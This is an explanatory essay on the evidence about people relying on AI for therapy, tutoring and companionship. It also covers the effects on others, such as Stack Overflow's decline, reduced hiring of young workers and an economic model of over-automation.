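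The researchers also told some patients the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled others, after all of them had consented to possible deception. Before treatment, patients expected human feedback to be more credible, but neither who wrote the feedback nor who they believed wrote it made a detectable difference to their symptoms. A patient who turned down AI feedback because it seemed second-rate might therefore have underestimated it, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries critics of AI.

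The trial was too small to show that the AI was as good as a person. Hlynsson and colleagues had planned for 480 participants and stopped at 263. To call the AI no worse, they had to rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points on a 68-point scale, but their estimate was compatible with a gap of almost 6 points in one direction or almost 4 in the other. They also excluded people at significant risk of suicide. Patients did most of the work on their own, so the trial is weak evidence about replacing a therapist who talks with a patient every week.

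Evidence on other chatbots is mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten trials with 1,301 participants and finds a moderate reduction in depression, of 0.40 standard deviations, but practically no effect on anxiety in eight trials that measured it. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested a product of their employer, Limbic. Limbic's blog post reports that users engaged with the material 2.4 times as much as people given a digital workbook. Users who chose its personalized features also became less anxious, but they may have been the more motivated patients.

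Most people who look for support from AI use an ordinary chatbot rather than a specially built product, so it matters how well ordinary chatbots work. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy app, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Depression and anxiety improved somewhat more with the therapy app, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. This pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit.

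For the man waiting until May 7, a supervised chatbot built for therapy looks like a good choice, at least over two or three months. The trials do not cover Maytal Eyal's friend, who left an in-person therapist for Claude, because none of them randomly assigned people to give up individual therapy for a general-purpose chatbot. An ethics board would probably object to a trial that did. The friend may be right that the arrangement suits her, but she can only compare how she feels now with how she felt before, not with how she would feel if she had stayed with her therapist.

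### Students who practice with AI and take the exam alone

The third test is easier to apply to tutoring because exams show what students can do without help. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues had Turkish high school students practice mathematics with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, among about 1,000 students, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice than those without it, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. If a class would normally average 50 out of 100 on both, its average would rise to 74 in practice and fall to about 42 on the exam.

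Bastani's team gave other students a version that drew on guidance from teachers and offered hints instead of answers, which reduced the harm. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this reduction is not evidence that the students learned more than they would have without AI. The comparison group had no tutor of any kind, so the experiment does not show how either version compares with a human tutor.

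GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but a better model might not have helped, because a student who copies its answers hands in more correct homework without getting more practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found signs of the same problem in millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time practicing word problems, which are easier to paste into a chatbot than problems about graphs. On supervised tests, they also did worse on word problems relative to graph problems.

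*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports three experiments in which AI improved people's performance in mathematics or reading while they could use it. After they lost access to it, they gave up sooner and did worse. These effects are short-term, and the experiments don't show whether they build up into a lasting loss of skill.

Other trials found that students learned from AI, sometimes as much as from a person. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,383 students either an hour with an AI tutor, an hour on a video call with an expert human tutor, or an hour of unrelated videos. The students then answered, without help, questions like those on the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or 1.5 to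 2 more correct answers out of 27.

Northcutt and colleagues found that students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors. The researchers had set 4.09 points as the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They could rule out a gap that large for the exam as a whole, but not for the verbal part alone, where students with human tutors gained the most on average. One of the cheapest AI tutors used about 7 cents' worth of computing per session, while an hour with a human tutor typically costs $75. The researchers tested everyone right after the lesson. They work for Handshake AI, which also recruited the students.

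The students in that trial had an hour to get better at something and no homework to hand in, so asking the AI for answers would have gained them nothing. That may be why they learned while Bastani's students did not.

For a twelve-year-old, the closest evidence comes from British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors who also helped by text chat. Students solved 66.2 percent of new problems on the next topic after AI tutoring, compared with 60.7 percent after human tutoring alone. The trial had only 165 students, and no school in it had done without tutors, since human tutors reviewed each AI message before a student saw it.

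The largest trial also kept its teachers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including coaches that asked questions, practice exams and simulated business clients, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them first. On exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally and by 0.32 with each student weighted equally. An effect of 0.3 would move a middle-ranked student ahead of about 62 percent of the class. The estimates are quite uncertain, and the student-level effect could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. Bastani, whose earlier work found harm, is a co-author.

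Some of those students also saw less of their teachers. About a quarter of the 25 instructors noticed changes in how students used human help, and one received fewer emails about course logistics and fewer visits during office hours. A student was pleased not to have to go to office hours with "every single minuscule question." This looks like a good trade for the students, provided they got nothing else of value from those visits.

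In a November 2026 review from Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education they collected, only 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, although neither use helped consistently. In one experiment with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar subject with AI knew more about it than the others, both immediately and a week later. The review found no evidence on whether such gains last much longer.

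Withholding answers is not a reliable fix either. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 college students in which those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better afterward than those who first got encouragement and hints. This is the reverse of the result in Turkey. The college students were older, and their hints came from an AI, whereas Bastani's team used guidance from teachers.

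The review is also relevant to the second test, because in several studies students enjoyed working with AI more or found the work easier, but learned no more than other students. A child who says her AI tutor is great may enjoy using it without getting better at fractions. Her parent could better judge what she has learned by giving her five problems on paper once a month.

None of these trials followed twelve-year-olds through a year with either an AI or a human tutor. The evidence suggests that children can learn a good deal from AI if they use it for explanations and practice, but may fall behind if they use it to finish homework. The case for AI is stronger for a family that could never have paid $40 a week, because the alternative is no tutor at all. The exams in these trials did not measure a tutor's side benefits, so they are an incomplete test for a parent who cares about those.

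### Company from AI

People often feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion, a chatbot meant to provide company. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that such a conversation relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The other person was a stranger, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes. The AI companion also helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an AI assistant designed for tasks. The relief appeared again in a week-long study and seems to have come mainly from feeling heard.

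Texting a stranger eased loneliness in the experiment where a supportive chatbot helped no more than a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that University of British Columbia researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to text a first-year student they did not know, text a chatbot named Sam, or write a sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

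Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the students. But the students responded more warmly to each other than to Sam, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that having a chance to give support makes people feel they matter. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the human group exchanged contact details at the end, while very few people kept talking to Sam. By that measure, the students endorsed human company more than the chatbot once they had tried it.

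The human group had the advantage of meeting their partners briefly in person before texting, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Outside a study, most lonely people are also not matched with a stranger who has agreed to text every day. For a student whose alternative is a journal, the chatbot was just as good for loneliness and better for mood.

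Walker and colleagues describe two other trials with more encouraging results. In one, university students who discussed their social problems with an AI companion for 14 days gained more confidence in dealing with people than students who kept a journal. In the other, an AI well-being app improved students' resilience and sense of connection over six weeks but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Both products had a more specific purpose than keeping someone company.

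*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined how people's responses to AI change over a month. The researchers altered the internal workings of an AI model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal and emotional matters, and others government policy.

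In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people grew sadder about the conversations ending, and those with a warm version became more interested in having an AI companion. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 11 people who discuss emotional matters with a warm AI, rather than politics with a cold one, one more person will develop this pattern. Such a person keeps choosing the AI while enjoying it less, so the fact that they choose it is poor evidence that it is good for them.

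Participants also felt better right after talking to a warm version than a cold one, though this benefit shrank with repetition. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to their mental health, loneliness or social connection. Those who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than a separate group that had talked to the AI only once. They may have missed a chance to use the time better, rather than been harmed by the AI.

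Surveys of people who chose to use AI companions are less reassuring and harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Across all users, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. But the 11.8 percent who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported well-being about half a standard deviation lower than the others, and the gap was larger among those who used them intensively or confided in them more.

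Companionship users also tended to have fewer friends and relatives to turn to. In an interview with Stanford University (2026), Zhang called AI companionship a "social snack," which relieves loneliness for a while but has little lasting benefit. People with few friends may then use it more, see others less and become lonelier. The survey results are consistent with this cycle, but they would be much the same if unhappy people sought out chatbots.

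### Why results over minutes and months can differ

De Freitas found relief from loneliness while Kirk found no lasting benefit, and both can be right. A lift in mood that is gone by morning shows up when people are asked how they feel now, but mostly not when they are asked about the past few weeks. Novelty also wears off, as it did with Kirk's warm versions.

Time also brings out the effects of whatever a person would have been doing otherwise. Suppose that an evening with a chatbot raises a man's mood by 5 points and the effect is gone the next day. Calling a friend raises it by only 3 points, because the friend is tired and wants to talk about her own job. But each call makes the friendship a little closer, which adds 0.1 points to every evening after it. On the first evening the chatbot wins, 5 to 3. If he calls every evening, the call catches up on the 21st, and on the 100th he is at

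3 + 99 × 0.1 = 12.9 points,

compared with 5 for an evening with the chatbot. An experiment that lasted one evening would favor the chatbot, and one that lasted 100 evenings would favor the friend. With a friendship that was not growing, or a friend who got sick of nightly calls, the chatbot could stay ahead.

The man in this example makes a mistake on the first evening. The first call is worth 3 points that night and another 9.9 points over the next 99 evenings, while the chatbot is worth 5. He chooses the chatbot because he doesn't count the call's later benefits. If someone told him about them, and he cared about his future evenings as much as this one, he would make the call.

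### Quinn's self-torturer

Better information would not help the man in the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). He is attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next, although he can easily tell widely separated settings apart (*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2011). Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he either stays where he was or moves up by one. He can never go back down. In the version given by The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), each move up earns him $10,000.

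In the first week he moves to setting 1, since he gets $10,000 for a change he cannot feel. The same reasoning takes him to 2, then to 3, and eventually to 1,000. By then he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0. Every step passes the first test, and a week later it passes the second, when he feels no different and is $10,000 richer. The series as a whole fails the third test badly, and he knew from the beginning what setting 1,000 was like.

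The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. This is irrational under standard theories of rational choice, in which preferences must be transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Quinn thought the self-torturer's preferences were quite understandable, and that the fault lay with a theory under which he should judge each step by itself.

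The most common solution, which Quinn also favored, is to make a plan. Before he starts, the self-torturer might decide to stop at setting 50, with $500,000 and only mild discomfort. When he gets there, though, setting 51 still looks better than 50. Defenders of the plan have to explain why he should stick to it when breaking it once would earn him another $10,000 and he wouldn't feel any difference in pain.

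In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the puzzle by looking at what the self-torturer is trying to do. He wants to live a reasonably comfortable life, but there is no particular setting at which his life stops being one. They call this a vague project. Writing a book is similar, because a writer can take any one afternoon off and still finish, but can't take them all off. A person with such a project can act irrationally over a series of choices even though no single choice is irrational.

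In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects that the self-torturer's case may be only a version of an ancient paradox about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing every grain does. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails, but hardly anyone concludes that a heap remains after all the sand is gone. If the self-torturer is making the same kind of error, his case gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

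Others deny that each step is worth taking. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that the wish to avoid pain is graded rather than vague, because a little more pain is a little worse. Suppose he would need at least $30 million to accept the pain of setting 1,000. That is an average of at least $30,000 for each of the thousand steps, but each step pays only $10,000, so at least one of them must be a bad bargain even if he cannot feel which. The post also points out that money is worth less to a person the more of it they have, so a tiny increase in pain may be well worth accepting for the first $10,000 but not for the last.

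This reply depends on whether a difference that nobody can feel can make someone worse off. If it cannot, the average proves nothing, because no single step adds any suffering. If it can, the puzzle becomes a practical problem, which the self-torturer can handle by occasionally comparing his current setting with 0 instead of with last week's. Portmore takes a third position in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, granting that moving up always satisfies the man's preferences better than staying, but arguing that at some settings it is still not what he ought to do.

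### Whether handing over one task at a time is similar

Leaving a therapist isn't much like the self-torturer's situation, because it is one large step and the person who takes it notices. A child who asks an AI for answers is closer, since no single answer makes her worse at fractions. But an exam will reveal the damage within months, so her parent's main problem is a lack of information.

Friendship fits Quinn's puzzle best. Suppose a woman calls an old friend every Sunday. One Sunday she is tired and talks to a chatbot instead, and neither friend could detect any weakening of the friendship. The same is true of the next Sunday she skips, and the one after. But if she skips all 52 in a year, she may no longer have a friend to call, and she might never have agreed to trade the friendship for 52 easier evenings. The replies to Quinn suggest that she could decide in advance to call at least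 twice a month, or occasionally ask herself how close they are compared with a year ago.

Unlike the self-torturer, who can try out setting 1,000 before he takes the first step, the woman cannot try out a life in which she confides mainly in AI. Nobody yet knows whether that life is as bad as the puzzle requires. After a month, Kirk's participants were not measurably worse off than people who had talked to the AI once. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks compared their usual use with none at all, rather than with slightly less, and their loneliness fell only a little. For many people, the series may end somewhere they find acceptable.

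Unlike the self-torturer, who cannot turn the dial back, she can also reverse course by calling her friend next Sunday. How well that works will depend partly on her friend, who may have found other things to do on Sundays after a year without her calls.

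## Effects on people who did not make the choice

The woman who skips her Sunday calls gets 52 easier evenings, while her friend loses a weekly conversation without having chosen anything. If the woman does not take that loss into account, it is a spillover. AI use can have four main kinds:

- People whom others used to ask for help lose company and the sense of being useful.
- Shared pools of help, such as a class group chat, shrink.
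- Beginners lose the work and mentoring through which they would have learned.
- Human tutors and therapists become scarcer or more expensive for people who still want one.

Each of these has a welcome opposite, such as a shorter waiting list for therapy.

### The person nobody asks

A retired engineer may enjoy it when his daughter calls to ask about her boiler. Suppose the first call of the week is worth 5 points to him and each further call is worth 1 point less, because he has other things to do. The sixth call is then worth nothing and the tenth −4. If he gets two calls a week and a chatbot replaces the second, he loses 4 points. If he gets ten and a chatbot replaces the last three, he gains 9. Chatbots can therefore hurt people who get few calls while relieving those who get too many.

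Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the people who gave up AI, so the survey doesn't show whether the coworkers some of them turned to for help were flattered or annoyed. If Ruo-Ning Li, who led the experiment on texting a stranger, is right that giving support makes people feel they matter, a student who takes her troubles to a chatbot deprives someone else of that feeling, and neither of them would have thought of it.

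People can feel less useful even when others still come to them for help. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. One student sometimes put her classmates' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers. When they thanked her for helping so much, she felt that she had done nothing.

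Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. A common theme was that people now ask Claude before they ask a colleague. One employee was relieved to no longer feel bad about taking up a colleague's time, while another, who likes working with people, was sad to need them less.

Friends and relatives of people in distress may often be relieved when those people turn to AI instead of them. Most of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues turned to AI to avoid burdening or worrying someone. These users considered the other person, so any harm comes from misjudging what that person wants. A husband who has listened to the same worry every night for a year probably welcomes the chatbot, but a sister who learns months later that her brother was in despair may wish he had called her.

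### Class chats and Stack Overflow

A question asked in public also helps people who never asked it. Suppose a student gets stuck on an assignment, and four classmates are about to get stuck in the same place. Posting in the class chat takes her ten minutes longer than asking AI. If she posts, each classmate can read the answer in one minute instead of spending six minutes working it out. If she asks AI instead, she saves ten minutes, but her classmates spend 20 more minutes in total.

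But the classmates can ask AI too. If that takes them two minutes each, they lose only four minutes in total because of her silence, and the class as a whole spends less time stuck. Beyond that, they mostly lose side benefits, such as finding out that four other people also thought the assignment was hard.

Students described changes of this kind to Hou and colleagues. One said every class used to have a busy group on Discord, a messaging platform, but hardly anyone posted in the groups for her new classes. Another stopped browsing the course forums once she used ChatGPT more, so she no longer saw other people's questions. Thirteen of the 17 students described AI coming between those who ask for help and those who give it. Eleven had noticed effects on their learning community, such as more isolation.

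The clearest effect of other people's choices was on a student who had chosen not to use AI at all. When she asked friends for a push in the right direction, they sent her code that ChatGPT had written. Another student missed the comfort of suffering through an assignment with a friend, but said that nobody was going to ask a friend if ChatGPT could solve the problem. Others were glad of the help, including one who no longer spent whole evenings stuck and had more time for the programming he enjoyed.

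Seventeen interviews can't show how common these changes are, and Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal. They had no message counts from before and after ChatGPT to compare. They also asked students directly how AI might be affecting their communities, which may have prompted the students to think of losses. One student who said his classmates had become less social added that this had affected him only a little, because he still asked his friends for their solutions.

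Better records exist for Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

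The counts vary somewhat with the date of the query, and they leave out questions that users or moderators have deleted. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by almost half before ChatGPT came out. Many programmers blame the site's harsh treatment of newcomers. PPC Land (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49 percent were closed, ignored or given negative scores without explanation. But the decline was much slower before ChatGPT. By PPC Land's count, annual questions fell by 28 percent between 2020 and 2022, from 1.86 million to 1.34 million. If they had kept falling at that rate, there would have been about 820,000 in 2025 instead of 108,981. AI is the obvious explanation for most of the difference.

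The absence of many of the missing questions may do little harm. The archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, though these counts don't show how many people read them. A study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, described in Knowledge at Wharton, found that the drop after ChatGPT's release came mainly from the most common questions. By seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9 percent of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

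Stack Overflow defends itself along the same lines. An executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) says that 64 percent of respondents to the company's latest survey visit the site less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking harder questions and checking AI's answers there. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

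The latest counts make this defense less convincing. Stack Overflow received about 66,000 questions a month in 2023. If 40.9 percent of them were novel, that was about 27,000. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were novel, the monthly number of novel questions would have fallen by 96 percent. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports that AI has also driven expert contributors away.

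Whether programmers are worse off depends on how well AI can do without the site. Cornelißen points out that a public answer stayed available to anyone who had the same problem two years later, along with warnings in the comments that it no longer worked in newer versions. Only the person who asked can see a chatbot's answer. AI models got much of their ability to answer programming questions from those public answers, and people now write hardly any about new programming tools. If models can learn enough from manuals and code, programmers have replaced a slow source of help with a faster one. If they can't, each person who asks a chatbot instead of posting publicly makes future AI slightly worse for others.

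Slashdot also quotes the company on a new service it is testing, where AI agents share and check solutions. The service might restore the supply of public answers, but people would not get to know one another by using it.

Shared work can flourish while the community behind it breaks up. Teams of volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of a commercial video game from the finished program, but by October 2026, hobbyists were doing it with AI. 404 Media reported that month that the hobbyist site decomp.dev was closing and that, according to its closing announcement, AI had broken the community side of the work. People who wanted reconstructed games could now get them sooner, but those who had come for the company of other volunteers lost it, whether or not they used AI themselves.

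### Beginners

A junior programmer can choose to ask AI instead of a senior colleague, but she has no say if the senior colleague gives AI the routine tasks she used to do, or if a company stops hiring juniors.

At Anthropic, one employee reported asking far more questions than before and putting 80 to 90 percent of them to Claude. Because the total number of questions rose, conversations with colleagues may have fallen by less than that. For example, if someone used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 40 in total, with 85 percent going to Claude, they still ask colleagues 6. About half of the staff said they worked with their teams as much as ever.

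A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster. By this account, the loss fell on the senior engineer. However, Anthropic makes Claude and its staff did not answer anonymously, so they may have played down Claude's drawbacks.

Faster answers may also leave out things that beginners don't know to ask about. One student in Hou's study valued talking with people because he learned things he had not been looking for. Another said that if he kept to himself, he might not know what jobs existed or how to improve his résumé. A fourth-year student on the board of a computing honor society saw much less contact between new and experienced students. Hou and colleagues expect reduced contact to hurt students most if their parents did not go to college, because those students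 cannot learn the unwritten rules at home.

Companies have another reason to train too few people, because other companies can hire them afterward. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on a beginner's pay and her trainers' time, while she does routine work worth $80,000. Once trained, she will be worth $60,000 more than her pay to whichever company employs her. Half of all beginners leave, so the company can expect $30,000 of that. It hires her because it expects $110,000 in value for its $100,000.

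Now AI can do the same routine work for $60,000. The company's expected return from training a beginner falls to $90,000, which is less than the cost, so it stops hiring beginners. It does so even though the return to all companies together would be $120,000, which is more than the cost. Each company is counting on others to train its future staff. But if AI could do the routine work for $10,000, the total return would be only $70,000, and training a beginner would not pay even counting every company's gain.

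The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which examined payroll records of millions of US workers through June 2026. It found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

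Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Together, these changes produce the 19 percent gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so about half of it comes from growth in the other occupations rather than from lost jobs.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) finds that the gap, which had been 15 percent a year earlier, comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people rather than from people leaving. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from textbooks, while experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge people pick up through practice and mentoring. If that pattern lasts, beginners will increasingly need the practical knowledge they used to gain in a first job.

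Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

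Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, accept that young workers are struggling but do not think AI is the cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November that year.

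The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it did not detect a fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian companies also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was reducing hiring.

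AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job, but these studies leave the size of the effect very uncertain. They also count jobs without measuring what beginners learn in them. A company may hire as many juniors as before but give AI the tasks that juniors used to practice on.

### Therapists and tutors for people who still want one

When some patients switch to AI, those who still want a therapist benefit at first. Suppose a therapist can take four new patients a week, five people a week ask for an appointment, and 40 are already waiting. The wait is ten weeks and growing. If two of the five start using a chatbot instead, the list shrinks by one person a week and is gone after 40 weeks. People who join the list during that time get an appointment sooner than they would have if no one had switched.

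After that, one of her four places stays empty every week. She might lower her fee to attract more patients, raise it to make up the lost income, or take another job.

The effect on the remaining patients depends largely on how easily the service can shrink. If 100 therapists in a city lose a quarter of their patients and 25 leave the profession, the other 75 can still see everyone who wants to come. If a town's only therapist leaves, her remaining patients have no one to see in town, much as everyone in Ithaca lost the trains. Group tutoring is also hard to shrink. If a room and a teacher cost $240 a week, twelve families pay $20 each. If six switch to AI, the other six must pay $40 each, and some of those may then leave as well.

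Private tutors don't need to fill a room, so they may lower their prices as families switch to AI. A university student who charges $40 might accept $30 rather than lose another family, which would save the family $10 at the student's expense.

Finding out which of these is happening would require tracking fees and hours together. If both fall, people want less human help, and those who still want it pay less for it. If hours fall while fees rise, providers are leaving faster than clients are. Surveys of AI users, such as the one by Ueda and colleagues, cover only clients, so they can't show whether other patients took the appointments that users gave up, though in psychiatry, where waits are long, other patients probably did.

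These losses also have to be weighed against the gains to people who had no help before. Suppose that 10 of 100 families employ a tutor. Then five switch to AI, the other five have to pay $10 a week more, and 40 families who could never afford a tutor start using an AI one. If the AI tutor is worth $5 a week more to each of those 40 than it costs, they gain $200 a week in total, while the five who kept their human tutors lose $50.

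Most of that gain goes to the people who chose AI, but some of it reaches others. A parent who gets help with her anxiety may be easier to live with, and a child who understands fractions takes up less of the teacher's time. Still, some people can be worse off even when there is a gain overall. One of the five families, for example, may have kept its tutor because the child could not learn from a screen.

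### The AI layoff trap

Employers who replace workers with AI also affect other companies, because workers who lose their jobs have less to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could lead companies to automate more than is good even for their own profits.

In the model, many identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share of its tasks to give to AI. Say that a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so that a firm saves 0.7 by replacing a worker. The worker makes up 30 percent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and is therefore 0.7 poorer. Workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell. The firms together therefore lose sales of

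0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The firms share the market equally. If there are 100 of them, the one that replaced the worker keeps the whole saving of 0.7 and loses only 0.0035 in sales. The other 99 bear the rest of the loss.

Firms don't automate everything, because each further task is harder to hand over than the last. If a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, automating slightly more brings an extra cost of kα per task, where k stands for the amount of friction. With k = 1, the extra cost is simply α. A firm keeps going until this cost equals the saving minus its own part of the lost sales. If there are N firms, that happens at

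α = 0.7 − 0.35/N.

When N is very large, the last term is close to zero and every firm automates 70 percent of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and automate only 0.7 − 0.35, or 35 percent, of their tasks.

The next table shows how one firm's profit changes for every 100 it used to pay in wages, compared with a market in which no firm automates. It assumes there are so many firms that no single one noticeably affects total sales.

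| | Others automate 35% | Others automate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −6.1 |
| This firm automates 70% | +12.3 | 0 |

Each firm earns about 6 more by automating 70 percent than by automating 35 percent, whatever the others do. So they all choose 70 percent, and they end up with the same profit they would have made without AI. Workers lose 49 percent of their income, compared with 24.5 percent if the firms had automated only 35 percent.

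The firms in the model foresee all of this, but neither foresight nor a promise to hold back would help them, because each firm would gain by breaking the promise. The problem grows with competition. A firm with no competitors would automate only 35 percent of its tasks, because all of the lost sales would be its own. Two firms would automate 52.5 percent of their tasks, and ten firms 66.5 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem.

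The result depends heavily on how much of their lost income workers recover. If they recovered 90 percent instead of 30, replacing a worker would reduce the firms' sales by only 0.05, and the best joint choice would be 65 percent, close to the 70 percent that firms choose on their own. If new jobs paid as well as the old ones, the two choices would be the same, and if they paid better, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect workers to recover less than they lose, as laid-off workers generally have in the past, but acknowledge that earlier technologies often led to better-paid work eventually.

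The trap also depends on where workers spend their money. Tutors spend very little on tutoring. If they spent 1 percent of their income on it, tutoring companies would automate 70 percent of tasks acting separately and 69.3 percent acting together. The tutors' other spending would fall too, but grocers and landlords would lose that income. The trap therefore affects a large part of the economy at once, rather than any one occupation.

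In the basic version, the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on what the firms sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if the owners do spend some of it this way, the gap narrows but usually does not close. By contrast, a parent who replaces a $40-a-week tutor with a $20-a-month subscription will probably spend the savings on something else, so most of the demand moves to other businesses instead of disappearing.

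The basic model also assumes that firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so prices fall when customers spend less. It counts the lower prices as lost revenue for firms but leaves out the benefit to buyers. The losses it calculates are therefore losses of money income, and they overstate how much less people could buy.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a risk rather than something already happening. The sign of it would be profits falling while companies lay off large numbers of people, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They note that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale, which agrees with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that AI has not caused widespread job losses so far.

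## How reliance on AI spreads and what makes it hard to reverse

A firm in the layoff trap does best by automating 70 percent of its tasks, whatever the other firms do. For many other choices, the best option depends on how many people have already chosen it. A woman whose friends still phone one another in the evening will probably keep calling them. But if most of them now talk to a chatbot instead, her calls may go unanswered, which gives her a reason to switch too.

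Reliance on AI could also last because people lose the skills they would need to work without it. Sociologists have studied the first kind of spread since the 1970s. Most models of the second kind that deal with generative AI are from 2026, as is much of the evidence.

### Friends who stop calling

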